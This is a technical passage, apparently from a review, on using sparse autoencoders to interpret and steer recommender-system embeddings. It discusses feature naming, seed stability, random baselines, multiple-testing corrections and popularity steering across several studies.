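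The penalty lowers the strengths, which introduces small errors in the reconstruction. With λ = 0.4, the exact code for u has a loss of 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76. Reducing both strengths by 0.2 changes the reconstruction to (2.72, 0.96) and lowers the loss to 0.08 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.68. TopK designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

### Preserving predicted scores

In a language model, each activation feeds into the next layer, and researchers usually train the autoencoder to reconstruct that activation. A recommender's output depends on a user vector and an item vector together. Arviv and colleagues argue that a small error in either vector can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on its direction. Two reconstructions of u with the same squared error, 0.5, illustrate this:

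| Vector | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | 3 | – |
| (3.5, 0.5) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| (3.5, 1.5) | 8.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.58 |

Arviv and colleagues add a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalizes changes in the recommender's scores. At each training step they sample user-item pairs, compute the scores from the original and the reconstructed vectors, and average the squared differences. The recommender stays fixed, but the error signal passes back through its scoring function to the autoencoder. This is especially useful for NCF, which computes scores with a neural network, so distances between vectors are a poor guide to differences in score.

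The extra term also helps when the recommender's training leaves the scale of each coordinate arbitrary, because a loss based only on vectors may then depend mostly on coordinates that happen to be large.

Without the extra term, the reconstructed vectors gave top-30 lists that matched the original lists poorly. Increasing the term's weight improved the match but made the codes less sparse. A score measuring the similarity of each feature's top items was highest at intermediate weights.

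### Genres and eras in two film models

The autoencoder for MovieLens-1M had only 22 features for vectors of 20 dimensions. For each feature, GPT-4.5 looked at the most strongly activating films and supplied a label if they had a common theme. Arviv and colleagues then measured purity, the share of a feature's top films that carry the matching label in the dataset. A dash means that they found no such feature:

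| Feature | Matrix factorisation, top 10 | Matrix factorisation, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.90 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 1990s action | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Drama | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Horror | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Animation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

NCF has no single feature for all action films, but it has one for action films of the 1990s, and the rest of the genre may be spread over other features. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, and a probe for action would be a better test.

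High purity is also less impressive for common genres. Drama is the most common genre in MovieLens, so a list that is 65% drama is much closer to a random selection than one that is 65% horror. The researchers also chose the autoencoder's settings to make each feature's top thirty items as similar as possible, which favours coherent features. They do not report whether the same features appear when the autoencoder is trained with a different random seed.

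For several features, nearly all of the 50 films share an attribute. On music data from Last.FM, 92% of the top 50 artists for a metal feature in matrix factorisation had the matching tag. Features for trance and reggae appeared only in matrix factorisation, and one for emo appeared only in NCF.

### Recovering planted behaviour patterns

Nobody knows every attribute that a model has learned from real data, so Kozaczuk and colleagues created synthetic data with known attributes. They had a language model define 75 behaviour patterns, such as coffee connoisseur, rock climber and new parent, and assigned each of 100,000 users two to six of them in varying proportions. Another language model wrote the users' purchase histories, in which 5 to 20% of purchases were unrelated to the assigned patterns.

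They trained SASRec on these histories and averaged its final activations to get a vector of 256 numbers per user. An autoencoder with 300 features then decomposed the vectors. A pattern counts as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the pattern's true direction. Alignment compares each user's estimated mix of patterns with the true one, also by cosine:

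| Method | Patterns recovered | Alignment with users' true mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% | 0.58 |
| FastICA, which looks for statistically independent directions | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means encoding | 52% | 0.45 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.25 |
| Topic model fitted to the raw purchases | – | 0.37 |
| Best possible linear estimate, fitted to the true mix | – | 0.78 |

K-means encoding represents each user by their similarity to the centres of k-means groups, with small values set to zero. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns. When the researchers retrained it on the same vectors, it recovered between 97% and 100%. When SASRec had only 64 dimensions, fewer than the number of patterns, the autoencoder recovered 71% of them and FastICA recovered none.

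The autoencoder had four times as many directions as k-means had groups (75), so it had more chances to match each pattern. In a related test on averaged product vectors, k-means with 512 groups recovered more patterns than the autoencoder at 48 dimensions or fewer. K-means was still worse at estimating how much of each pattern a user had, so the number of directions doesn't explain the whole difference.

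The researchers also built each synthetic user as a mixture of patterns and shuffled the order of each history before training. The experiment is good evidence that the method works when its assumption is true, but it can't show that real users are mixtures of this kind.

### Searching for buyers and film fans

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the method on real data by searching for users in plain language. Given a query such as "Fans of David Lynch films", a language model picks the features with relevant names, and the system ranks users by the combined strength of those features. If n users truly match the query, lift is the proportion of matching users in the top n divided by the proportion among all users. A lift of 2 means the top n contains twice as many matching users as a random selection of n users would on average.

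The purchase data covered 5,027 American consumers, with vectors of 128 numbers based on how often they bought from each product category. The film data was MovieLens-1M. A simpler alternative compared the query with the text of each user's categories or film titles:

| Search | Sparse autoencoder | FastICA | K-means encoding | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in six product categories | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
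| New parents and people who had moved home | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| Film fans, SASRec | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| Film fans, BERT4Rec | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 1.64 |

On purchases, the autoencoder had higher lift than k-means encoding. The difference was small for product categories and larger for life events, and it was statistically significant for both. On films, neither lift nor AUC differed significantly between the two methods for either recommender.

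Kozaczuk and colleagues claim that, on films, the autoencoder's features overlap less than those from k-means. The autoencoder gave a score above zero to about 98% of the users who matched a query, while k-means did so for 81 to 85%. The five k-means features most typical of *Jurassic Park* viewers all described some kind of comedy, while the autoencoder's five included thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction. A team that already groups its users with k-means would gain little in search by switching to the autoencoder, but might get a more varied description of each audience.

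The film results also depend on a crude definition of a fan. Anyone who watched at least three films whose titles match a list of patterns counts as one. By this rule, 1,724 of the 6,040 users are fans of classic samurai films, more than the 1,682 fans of Disney animation. This is probably because the pattern for Kurosawa's *Ran* also matches titles such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Young Frankenstein*. The researchers also checked the methods against age, gender and occupation, which they had kept out of the whole process. The autoencoder's AUC was 0.58 to 0.60, compared with 0.54 for text comparison and 0.50 for guessing. K-means encoding also beat text comparison on this check, so the result supports sparse codes in general more than autoencoders in particular.

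### Split features and nested dictionaries

An autoencoder may divide one attribute among several features. Suppose dog owners have the vector 5 × (0.8, 0.6) and cat owners 5 × (0.6, 0.8). A general pet feature at (0.71, 0.71) covers most of both vectors, but each user needs a second feature to make up the difference, and the two strengths add up to about 5.66. With separate dog and cat features, each user needs only one, with a strength of 5. The penalty therefore favours two narrow features over a general one, even if the inspector would prefer the general one.

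In the synthetic data, Kozaczuk and colleagues could measure the harm from splitting one attribute across several features. With averaged product vectors of 128 dimensions, the typical correlation between a feature's strength and its best-matching pattern was about 0.35, and it rose to about 0.70 after they merged features whose directions had a cosine above 0.45. On the SASRec vectors, merging raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.54 but slightly reduced the alignment with users' true mixes. Merging is harder to check on real data, where nobody knows whether two similar features are halves of one attribute or two related attributes.

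A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature suppresses a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a language-model feature for words beginning with L that may not activate on "lion" because that word has its own feature. Something similar could explain why NCF has a feature for 1990s action films but none for action films in general.

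Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address both problems by ordering the features. They are trained to reconstruct the vector from the first few features alone, from a larger group that includes those few, and so on. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all these groups, so the early features have to be general and the later ones can add detail.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, extracted 50 features from matrix factorisation vectors for 182,207 fashion products from Amazon. The features were in groups of 5, 10, 15 and so on. A language model labelled most of features 0 to 21 "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", while features 36 to 49 had more specific labels, such as types of women's clothing or footwear.

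This looks like the intended hierarchy, but the label "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" could describe almost anything in a fashion catalogue. The early features may represent either broad attributes or mixtures that the language model couldn't identify. The study reports no feature labels for an ordinary autoencoder, so it can't show that the nesting produced the pattern.

Feature 3 was labeled women's clothing, yet the cosine similarity between its top items was among the lowest of all the features. Alfasi and colleagues take this as evidence that a feature can have a clear label even when its top items' vectors are not close together. But women's products make up 53% of this model's recommendations, so a fairly random set of items could also look like women's clothing. Feature 3 also contradicts their statement that gender appears only among the later features.

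Arviv and colleagues used a nested autoencoder too. It made little difference on film data, but on music data the early features covered large audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones covered small genres, such as Nordic melodic death metal.

### Names from top examples

Most researchers now use a language model to name features, though people could name a few dozen by hand. Kozaczuk and colleagues show the model ten users with high strengths for a feature and ten without the feature. The model names the pattern that distinguishes the two groups, describes it in a sentence and gives a confidence score. The search excludes features with a confidence below 0.6, about a third of the autoencoder's features on films.

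A name based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the rest. For the action feature in matrix factorisation, 90% of the top ten films are action films, but only 65% of the top 20 and 60% of the top 50 are. A better test is to give the name to a second language model and have it predict which new examples have the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 texts that activate a feature at various strengths and 50 that do not, so guessing scores 0.5. An inspector could do the same with users' histories.

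A language model may also name a feature after a taste when the feature responds only to how many films a person has watched, as some did on MovieLens. Heavy watchers have seen many kinds of films, so the model can easily find a theme in their histories. Kozaczuk and colleagues compared each feature's top users with other users who had watched similar numbers of films. If no genre or era was significantly more common among the top users, they relabelled the feature as heavy watching.

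The language model can also add information that the recommender never received. One *Jurassic Park* feature is called "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster", but the naming process used only titles, release years and genres, so the judgement of quality must come from what the language model learned about the films elsewhere. For the purchase data, where the vectors contain only product categories, the language model was instructed not to make claims about brands or prices.

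The results may change if a different model names the features. Renaming the features of one purchase autoencoder with Llama 3.3, an open model, produced names similar in meaning to those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a typical cosine of 0.64 to 0.69, compared with about 0.3 for names of different features. But Llama assigned a confidence of about 92% to every name, so the confidence filter excluded nothing. The autoencoder's lead over FastICA in finding people with life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03 in lift, so much of that lead had depended on how the features were named and selected.

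When the vectors come from text, features can be named more directly. *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on vectors of product reviews and lists the words whose vectors are closest to each feature. This doesn't work for vectors learned only from behaviour, because words have no vectors in that space.

### Training a language model to describe a vector

An inspector could ask a language model about a whole vector instead of naming features one at a time. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a model for this at Google, described in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*. A small network called an adapter converts a film's vector into the form the language model uses for words. The inspector can then prompt the model for a plot summary or a negative review, with the converted vector in place of the film's title.

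Another language model wrote the example answers from the film's title. The researchers first trained only the adapter, then the adapter and the language model together, because training did not work reliably without the two stages. They tested 24 tasks with 100 human raters. The average rating for agreement with the plot was 0.87 out of 1 for summaries, but 0.37 for descriptions of what two films have in common.

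They also converted each answer back into a vector and compared it with the original one. The cosine similarity for summaries was 0.91, but how good that is depends on how similar the descriptions of two unrelated films would be. The check is useful because it also works at points where no film exists, such as halfway between two films.

But the film vectors came from plot descriptions and reviews, not from viewing behaviour. Beková and Alves found that vectors of this kind can reveal which film they represent. The language model could therefore identify the film and repeat facts it learned in training, including details that are not in the vector.

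A second version described users from matrix factorisation vectors, based only on ratings. Its example answers were profiles a language model had written from five films each user liked and five they disliked. For this version, Tennenholtz and colleagues propose a more useful test, which is whether a separate ranking model can predict the user's preferences from the generated profile alone. An inspector should also give the ranking model a random user's profile for comparison, because a profile full of popular tastes might predict almost anyone's preferences fairly well.

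### Different features from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language-model activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with about 32,000 features on a small language model, but only 30% for those with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

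Training more autoencoders did not solve the problem. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Predictions based on its name scored 0.865 on new examples, but the feature matched to it in the other run was unrelated. A good name therefore does not show that a feature will reappear.

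Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In a large study across models and autoencoder designs, the features that reappeared across runs accounted for most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, but together they often covered the same small region of the space in every run, though each run divided that region differently.

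This can happen in the running example too. One run can give u = 1.8 d₁ + 2.6 d₂, and another can give u = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Both are exact and use the same plane, but a name that fits d₁ may fit neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1). The inspector can then report the plane but should not rely on the individual directions.

In recommender studies, the features an autoencoder learns may depend less on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds when autoencoders were smaller, and when they used a penalty on total activation strength instead of TopK. Kozaczuk and colleagues used this penalty and small autoencoders, with 512 or 1,024 features on real data. They averaged their search results over several seeds, but this doesn't show that the same features reappeared.

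An inspector can check directly whether two autoencoders learned the same features. If both were trained on the same vectors, the inspector can pair features by direction, as Paulo and Belrose did. Retraining the recommender with a new seed changes its coordinates, so in that case the inspector should pair features by how closely their strengths agree across the same users or items.

### Random baselines

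Korznikov and colleagues asked whether autoencoders need to learn meaningful features to do well on the usual tests. They first made synthetic vectors of 100 numbers, adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions to make each vector. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the vectors. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, so rare tastes may be the hardest to find in a recommender.

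They then trained autoencoders on a language model while keeping parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values. In one version, the soft-frozen decoder, each feature's direction could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its features were almost as easy to name as those of a normal autoencoder (0.88 versus 0.90), and it explained nearly as much of the variation (0.79 versus 0.85). At one setting, even completely random directions matched normal training at detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance.

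The soft-frozen decoder isn't really a random baseline, so its result is less damaging than it seems. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine close to zero, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were fully fixed, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58, and the autoencoder was clearly worse at changing one fact without affecting others.

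When Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the soft-frozen decoder on their synthetic users, it performed about as well as the normal autoencoder only when there were far more features than dimensions, for example 300 features for 16 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, compared with four for the real purchase and film data. This makes the objection less worrying for recommenders, but Kozaczuk and colleagues did not test the soft-frozen decoder on the real data, where it would have been most informative.

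The two synthetic experiments also differ greatly in difficulty, since finding 75 patterns in 256 dimensions is much easier than finding 3,200 directions in 100. Nobody knows how many attributes a real recommender represents, so it is unclear which experiment is the better guide. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. An inspector can therefore also train a version with random directions. If its features are just as easy to name, the names are not evidence that training found anything.

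### Recommenders trained to be interpretable

An autoencoder added after training always loses something. A developer can avoid this by making the recommender's own vectors sparse. Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, did so with ELSA, a model that represents users by adding up the vectors of their items. During training they gradually set more of each item's numbers to zero, until only the largest remained. The table gives NDCG@100 for the original model and for two versions that keep 128 numbers per item:

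| Data | Original ELSA | Sparse from training | Autoencoder added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodbooks-10k | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.436 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.391 |
| Netflix Prize | 0.395 | 0.393 | 0.341 |

The added autoencoder reduced accuracy by 9 to 14%. Training it to preserve predicted scores, as Arviv and colleagues do, might have reduced this loss. Vančura and colleagues also grouped books by their strongest dimension and had a language model name the groups, which included detective fiction and children's classics. They judged these groups only by looking at examples. The approach is attractive for a new recommender, but it doesn't reveal what an existing one has learned.

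Disentangled training encourages each dimension of a model's representation to capture a separate attribute, often by adding a penalty to the loss. MacridVAE, a well-known example, assumes that people choose items for several distinct purposes and tries to represent each purpose separately. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models separate attributes as intended, comparing MacridVAE with four other recommenders on films, CDs, children's books and local businesses.

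Researchers grouped item tags into attributes and assigned an attribute to a user if at least half of the user's items had it. For each attribute, they trained a probe on the user vectors and recorded how much the probe relied on each dimension. A dimension has a disentanglement score of 1 if it is useful for predicting only one attribute, and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. With four attributes, a dimension that is equally useful for two of them and useless for the others scores 0.5.

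There was no consistent relationship between disentanglement and accuracy. MacridVAE was the most accurate model on all four datasets but the most disentangled on only one. On CDs, PureSVD, a plain matrix factorisation, had a higher disentanglement score than MacridVAE (0.264 compared with 0.202) but a much lower NDCG@10 (0.029 compared with 0.162). PureSVD orders its dimensions by strength, so they are not arbitrary as they are in most matrix factorisation. This may partly explain its disentanglement score.

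Disentanglement correlated with interpretability, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95. But the interpretability measures used the same probes, and were high when probes for different attributes relied on different dimensions. Both scores therefore measure much the same thing, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The study did not ask people whether they found the dimensions easier to understand.

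The scores were also hard to reproduce. An earlier study reported a disentanglement of 0.745 for one model on MovieLens-1M, while Dervishaj and colleagues obtained 0.188. They may have used different attributes from the earlier study, because the datasets don't contain a definitive list of attributes and each team has to construct its own. Sparse autoencoders can find features without such a list, but scoring how well those features match real attributes still requires one.

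## Checking whether a finding affects recommendations

Suppose one feature of a sparse autoencoder is strongest for people who watch a lot of science fiction. The pattern may be a coincidence. Even if it is real, changing the feature may make no difference to the films the model recommends, or to the ones the service finally shows.

### Chance matches among 40,960 pairs

Testing each of an autoencoder's 2,048 features against each of a catalogue's 20 attributes takes 40,960 tests. Even if no feature were related to any attribute, about 410 pairs would pass at the 1% significance level. If 1,000 pairs passed, up to about 40% of them could therefore be flukes, and the inspector wouldn't know which.

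The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 1% becomes about 0.000024%. The probability of even one false match is then at most 1%, but weak, real relations no longer pass. With 1,000 independent films, a correlation must be about 0.16 to pass, compared with about 0.08 under the original threshold.

When many features resemble each other, shuffling misses fewer real correlations than treating each feature as a separate test. The inspector shuffles the attribute labels among the films, recomputes every correlation, and records the highest. After 1,000 repetitions, a correlation in the original data counts if it exceeds 99% of these maxima. The inspector must shuffle labels among films rather than individual viewings, because a film's genre is the same every time somebody watches it.

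Both methods require the inspector to know how many pairs the search covered. Someone who scrolls through 300 features and remembers the one that looked like film noir has made at least 300 comparisons, even without calculating anything.

### New users, items and seeds

The simplest protection against chance matches is to repeat the test on data not used in the search. If 410 chance matches are retested independently at the 1% level, about four will pass. Before running the second test, the inspector should write down the feature, the attribute, the expected direction and the measure. If the claim fails and the inspector revises it, the revised claim needs to be tested on fresh data.

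Testing a feature on new users is not enough when the attribute belongs to items, such as a film's genre. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) found several features that activated mainly on one popular film. Westerns made up 1.5% of viewings in their film data. If one film accounted for a tenth of those, a feature that activated only on that film would have a correlation of 0.31 with the western genre. The correlation would be about the same in any large group of new users, since each group's viewings would include the same film.

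The inspector can prevent this by hiding the genre labels of, say, a fifth of the films during the search and using only those films to confirm the finding. The recommender can still train on those films.

Finally, the inspector retrains the recommender and the autoencoder with different random seeds, matches features between runs by how closely their strengths agree, and counts the runs in which the relation reappears. A relation found in only one run may still matter to a service that uses that particular model, but it will probably disappear when the model is retrained.

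### How steering works

Confirmation establishes that a feature and an attribute go together. To find out whether the recommendations depend on the feature, the inspector has to change it. Steering with a sparse autoencoder takes five steps:

1. Run the recommender on a user's history and stop at the layer where the autoencoder was trained.
2. Encode the vector at that layer as a list of feature strengths.
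3. Set the chosen feature to a new strength and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the list into a vector and put it in place of the original.
5. Run the rest of the model and rank the items.

In the running example, user u = (3, 1) has a strength of 1.8 for the feature d₁ = (0.8, −0.6) and 2.6 for d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first strength to zero leaves 2.6 × d₂ = (1.56, 2.08):

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Ranking |
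|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 7.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | A, B, C |
| First feature removed | 5.20 | 5.72 | 1.56 | B, A, C |
| Equal change along d₂ | 3.40 | 1.04 | 1.92 | A, C, B |

The last row subtracts 1.8 × d₂ instead, which also reorders the list. Any large enough push will change the ranking, so a changed list alone is not evidence that the first feature has a distinctive effect. The evidence has to be a particular change, such as B rising, that the inspector predicted and that other pushes of the same size do not produce.

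If the model ranks items by dot product and the inspector steers the final user vector, each item's score changes by the change in the feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of the feature's direction and the item's vector. This amount is the same for every user, so the inspector can calculate all the score changes without an experiment and needs one only to find out how many lists change. As the strength grows, the user's own tastes affect the ranking less, until everyone receives the same list. If the inspector steers an earlier layer, later layers transform the change, and the inspector has to run the model to see its effect.

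The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing the original vector with it can alter the recommendations even if the inspector changes no feature. The inspector should therefore compare recommendations from the edited reconstruction with those from the unedited one. Alternatively, the inspector can add only the difference, (new strength − old strength) × d, to the original vector, which keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

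### Steering genres in two sequence models

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained the recommenders BERT4Rec and GPTRec (which is very similar to SASRec) on MovieLens-20M. They also trained GPTRec on Music4All, a set of listening histories. Each model had three layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and learned only from the order of users' choices. They held out the most recent 10% of users for testing, and trained the recommender on 60% of the remaining users and the autoencoder on the other 40%.

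The main autoencoder had 2,048 features and worked on the output of the first layer. With GPTRec on films, replacing that output with its reconstruction reduced NDCG@10 from 0.100 to 0.098, the hit rate from 0.174 to 0.172, and catalogue coverage from 21.7% to 21.0%. However, the code was not very sparse, with an average of 102 features active at a time, more than the 64 numbers in the vector they described. A stronger sparsity penalty reduced this average to 29 but also lowered NDCG@10 to 0.095.

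For each of 19 genres, the researchers picked the feature whose strength correlated best with whether the film at that point in the history belonged to the genre. Sensitivity is the share of the genre's viewings on which the feature was active:

| Genre | Correlation | Sensitivity | Share of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.708 | 0.885 | 6.6% |
| Sci-fi | 0.637 | 0.868 | 18.2% |
| Western | 0.436 | 0.576 | 1.5% |
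| Action | 0.378 | 0.437 | 31.1% |
| Drama | 0.315 | 0.369 | 47.0% |
| Crime | 0.290 | 0.343 | 19.5% |
| Mean of all 19 | 0.438 | 0.571 | 15.1% |

A correlation of 0.708 means a linear relation accounts for half of the variation, and 0.438 means about a fifth. Horror therefore has a fairly good feature of its own, while drama and crime do not. Features for directors and actors did better than those for genres, with mean correlations of 0.52 and 0.51.

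The best of the 64 original coordinates had a mean correlation of only 0.20 with the genres. This comparison favours the autoencoder, which had 2,048 candidates for each genre, so a comparison with 2,048 random directions would have been fairer. Klenitskiy and colleagues also don't describe using separate data to choose the best features and to score them. A correlation of 0.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance in a dataset this large, but the lower correlations are probably somewhat inflated.

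The researchers then steered the features for action, children's films, fantasy, sci-fi and westerns, setting each to values from −10 to 10 at the last position in every test user's history. The matching genre's share of the top ten rose steadily with the setting, from almost nothing to very high. Before steering, one user's list consisted mainly of action films and thrillers. With the sci-fi feature set to 5, every film on the list was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the user's other interests still had an effect.

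Settings between −2 and 2 mostly reduced NDCG and catalogue coverage by less than 10%, while settings beyond 5 in either direction could reduce them substantially. Some loss is unavoidable here because the held-out film is one the user chose without steering. A list filled with science fiction will contain that film less often, even if the user would have been happy with science fiction.

For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe for each genre on the same activations and steered along its direction. The probes' mean correlation with the genres was about 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder's features, as expected, since the probes were trained on genre labels. Yet the two methods steered sci-fi, action and fantasy about equally well. The probe was better for children's films and the autoencoder for westerns. How well a direction predicts an attribute therefore does not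 reliably indicate how well it controls that attribute. A developer who has labels and knows which genre to control has little reason to train an autoencoder to do it.

Intervening on a feature can reveal that its label is wrong. In BERT4Rec, the feature that correlated best with westerns had a correlation of just 0.158. Raising the feature's activation greatly increased the number of war films recommended and hardly affected the number of westerns. The researchers conclude that the feature represents war and that the autoencoder learned no useful feature for westerns.

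### Steering by tags in two collaborative autoencoders

The same method can succeed in one recommender and fail in another. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) compared ELSA with MultVAE, a deeper network that compresses a user's history and predicts items from the compressed version. They used films from MovieLens-25M and songs from the Million Song Dataset, with separate users for training and testing.

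They trained 288 sparse autoencoders to study reconstruction. For ELSA's vectors of 1,024 numbers, keeping only eight active features preserved 87% of the original NDCG@20, and keeping 32 preserved 94%. Training the autoencoder to match the vector's direction instead of its exact position raised the result with 32 features to 97%. The same change badly damaged MultVAE's recommendations, because MultVAE also depends on the vector's exact position.

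To name the features, the researchers ran the model on each film alone and combined the resulting feature activations with the tags that MovieLens users had given the film. For each tag, they chose a "unique" feature, the one most specific to that tag, and a "representative" feature, the one the tag activates most distinctively.

They steer by mixing. The strengths z are first scaled to add up to one, and then

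new z = (1 − α) × z + α × (1 for the chosen feature, 0 for all others)

User u's strengths of 1.8 and 2.6 become 0.41 and 0.59. Suppose the chosen feature is the third one in the example, d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6). With α = 0.15, the new code is (0.35, 0.50, 0.15), and the ranking is still A, B, C. With α = 0.5, film B moves to the top. α is easy to interpret because it is the share of the user's profile that the chosen feature replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

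One test user had watched 33 films, mainly classic Hollywood, musicals and film noir. Boosting the love-story feature at α = 0.15 added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing taste.

For a broader test, the researchers held out a random fifth of each user's films, found the tag most overrepresented among them compared with the rest of the user's films, and steered towards it. This measures how well steering works when the right tag is already known, so it gives little evidence about how well the tag could be guessed automatically. With ELSA, mild steering (α = 0.1) moved the recommendations towards the tag while keeping them relevant, and representative features worked better than unique ones. With MultVAE, representative features failed completely because the same features were the best match for many different tags.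 Unique features worked to some extent, but less well than in ELSA.

MultVAE had looked like the better model to steer beforehand because, by one of the researchers' measures, its features were the most selective, each responding to a small set of tags. Relying on that measure alone would have led to choosing the wrong model.

### Popularity features and random controls

Two studies of popularity show that random changes can produce much of the effect that an inspector hopes to attribute to a feature. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) attached an autoencoder to SASRec and fed it artificial users who had chosen only popular or only unpopular items. For each feature, they computed Cohen's d, which is the difference in the feature's average strength between the two groups, divided by the typical spread within them. Their method, PopSteer, then lowers the features that favour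 popular items and raises the others, by an amount that grows with d.

The control added random noise to the same number of features. On MovieLens-1M, with an autoencoder of 4,096 features, the results were as follows. Long-tail share is the proportion of recommendations that go to the least popular items, which together account for about a fifth of all interactions:

| Features changed | NDCG@10, PopSteer | NDCG@10, noise | Long-tail share, PopSteer | Long-tail share, noise |
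|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1166 | 0.1166 | 49% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 0.1169 | 0.1123 | 51% | 53% |
| 2,048 | 0.1167 | 0.1129 | 53% | 54% |
| 3,072 | 0.1135 | 0.1103 | 57% | 55% |
| 4,096 | 0.1106 | 0.1110 | 62% | 55% |

Changing every feature raised the long-tail share by 13 percentage points and lowered NDCG by 5%. On the Last.fm music data, the share rose from 87% to 92% and NDCG fell by 3%.

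Ahmadov and Mansoury write that PopSteer was consistently fairer than noise, but on MovieLens noise produced a higher long-tail share when they changed 1,024 or 2,048 features. Noise also reduced accuracy more in those cases. Random noise can evidently push unpopular films into the top ten just by disturbing the order, so a higher long-tail share alone is poor evidence that the changed features encode popularity. The results for 4,096 features are much stronger evidence because the two methods had about the same accuracy there.

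The noise also differed in size from the targeted change, since the researchers tuned each method separately. Their follow-up includes a better control. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, applied the same set of increases and decreases to randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least five users' top tens. The threshold is the value of Cohen's d that a feature had to exceed to be changed:

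| Data | Threshold | PopSteer | Random features | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.0 | 56.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| BeerAdvocate (beers) | 1.0 | 29.4% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 1.0 | 35.9% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 1.5 | 34.1% | 34.5% | 33.8% |

On films and beers, choosing the right features clearly mattered. On Yelp it mattered much less, and at the strictest threshold the random features did slightly better.

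A single random direction can have an unusually large or small effect, so an inspector should try perhaps 99, each changing the vector by the same length as the chosen feature does. If the feature has a larger effect than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%. Randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder are a stricter control than arbitrary directions, because they also correspond to variation in the data.

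In the 2026 study, weakening the features linked to popular items spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, while weakening those linked to unpopular items made them less even. Noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is perhaps the best evidence in either paper that the features are related to popularity.

### Side effects and unusual vectors

A change can have the intended effect and still be unwelcome. When Schirmer and colleagues tested PopSteer, it shifted recommendations toward less popular items, but they generally matched the popularity of each user's past choices less closely. For example, people who like blockbusters got fewer of them. A measure averaged over the catalogue would count the change as an improvement.

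*Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that steering a language model along one feature also moves it along features with similar directions. An inspector can look for these side effects before steering by listing the features that have high cosine similarity with the chosen one. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' experiments, raising the fantasy feature also increased recommendations of adventure films, while raising the feature for children's films reduced recommendations of drama, thrillers and crime. Recommendation lists have a fixed length, so an increase in one genre always displaces something. It is therefore useful to compare this displacement with the displacement that random changes cause.

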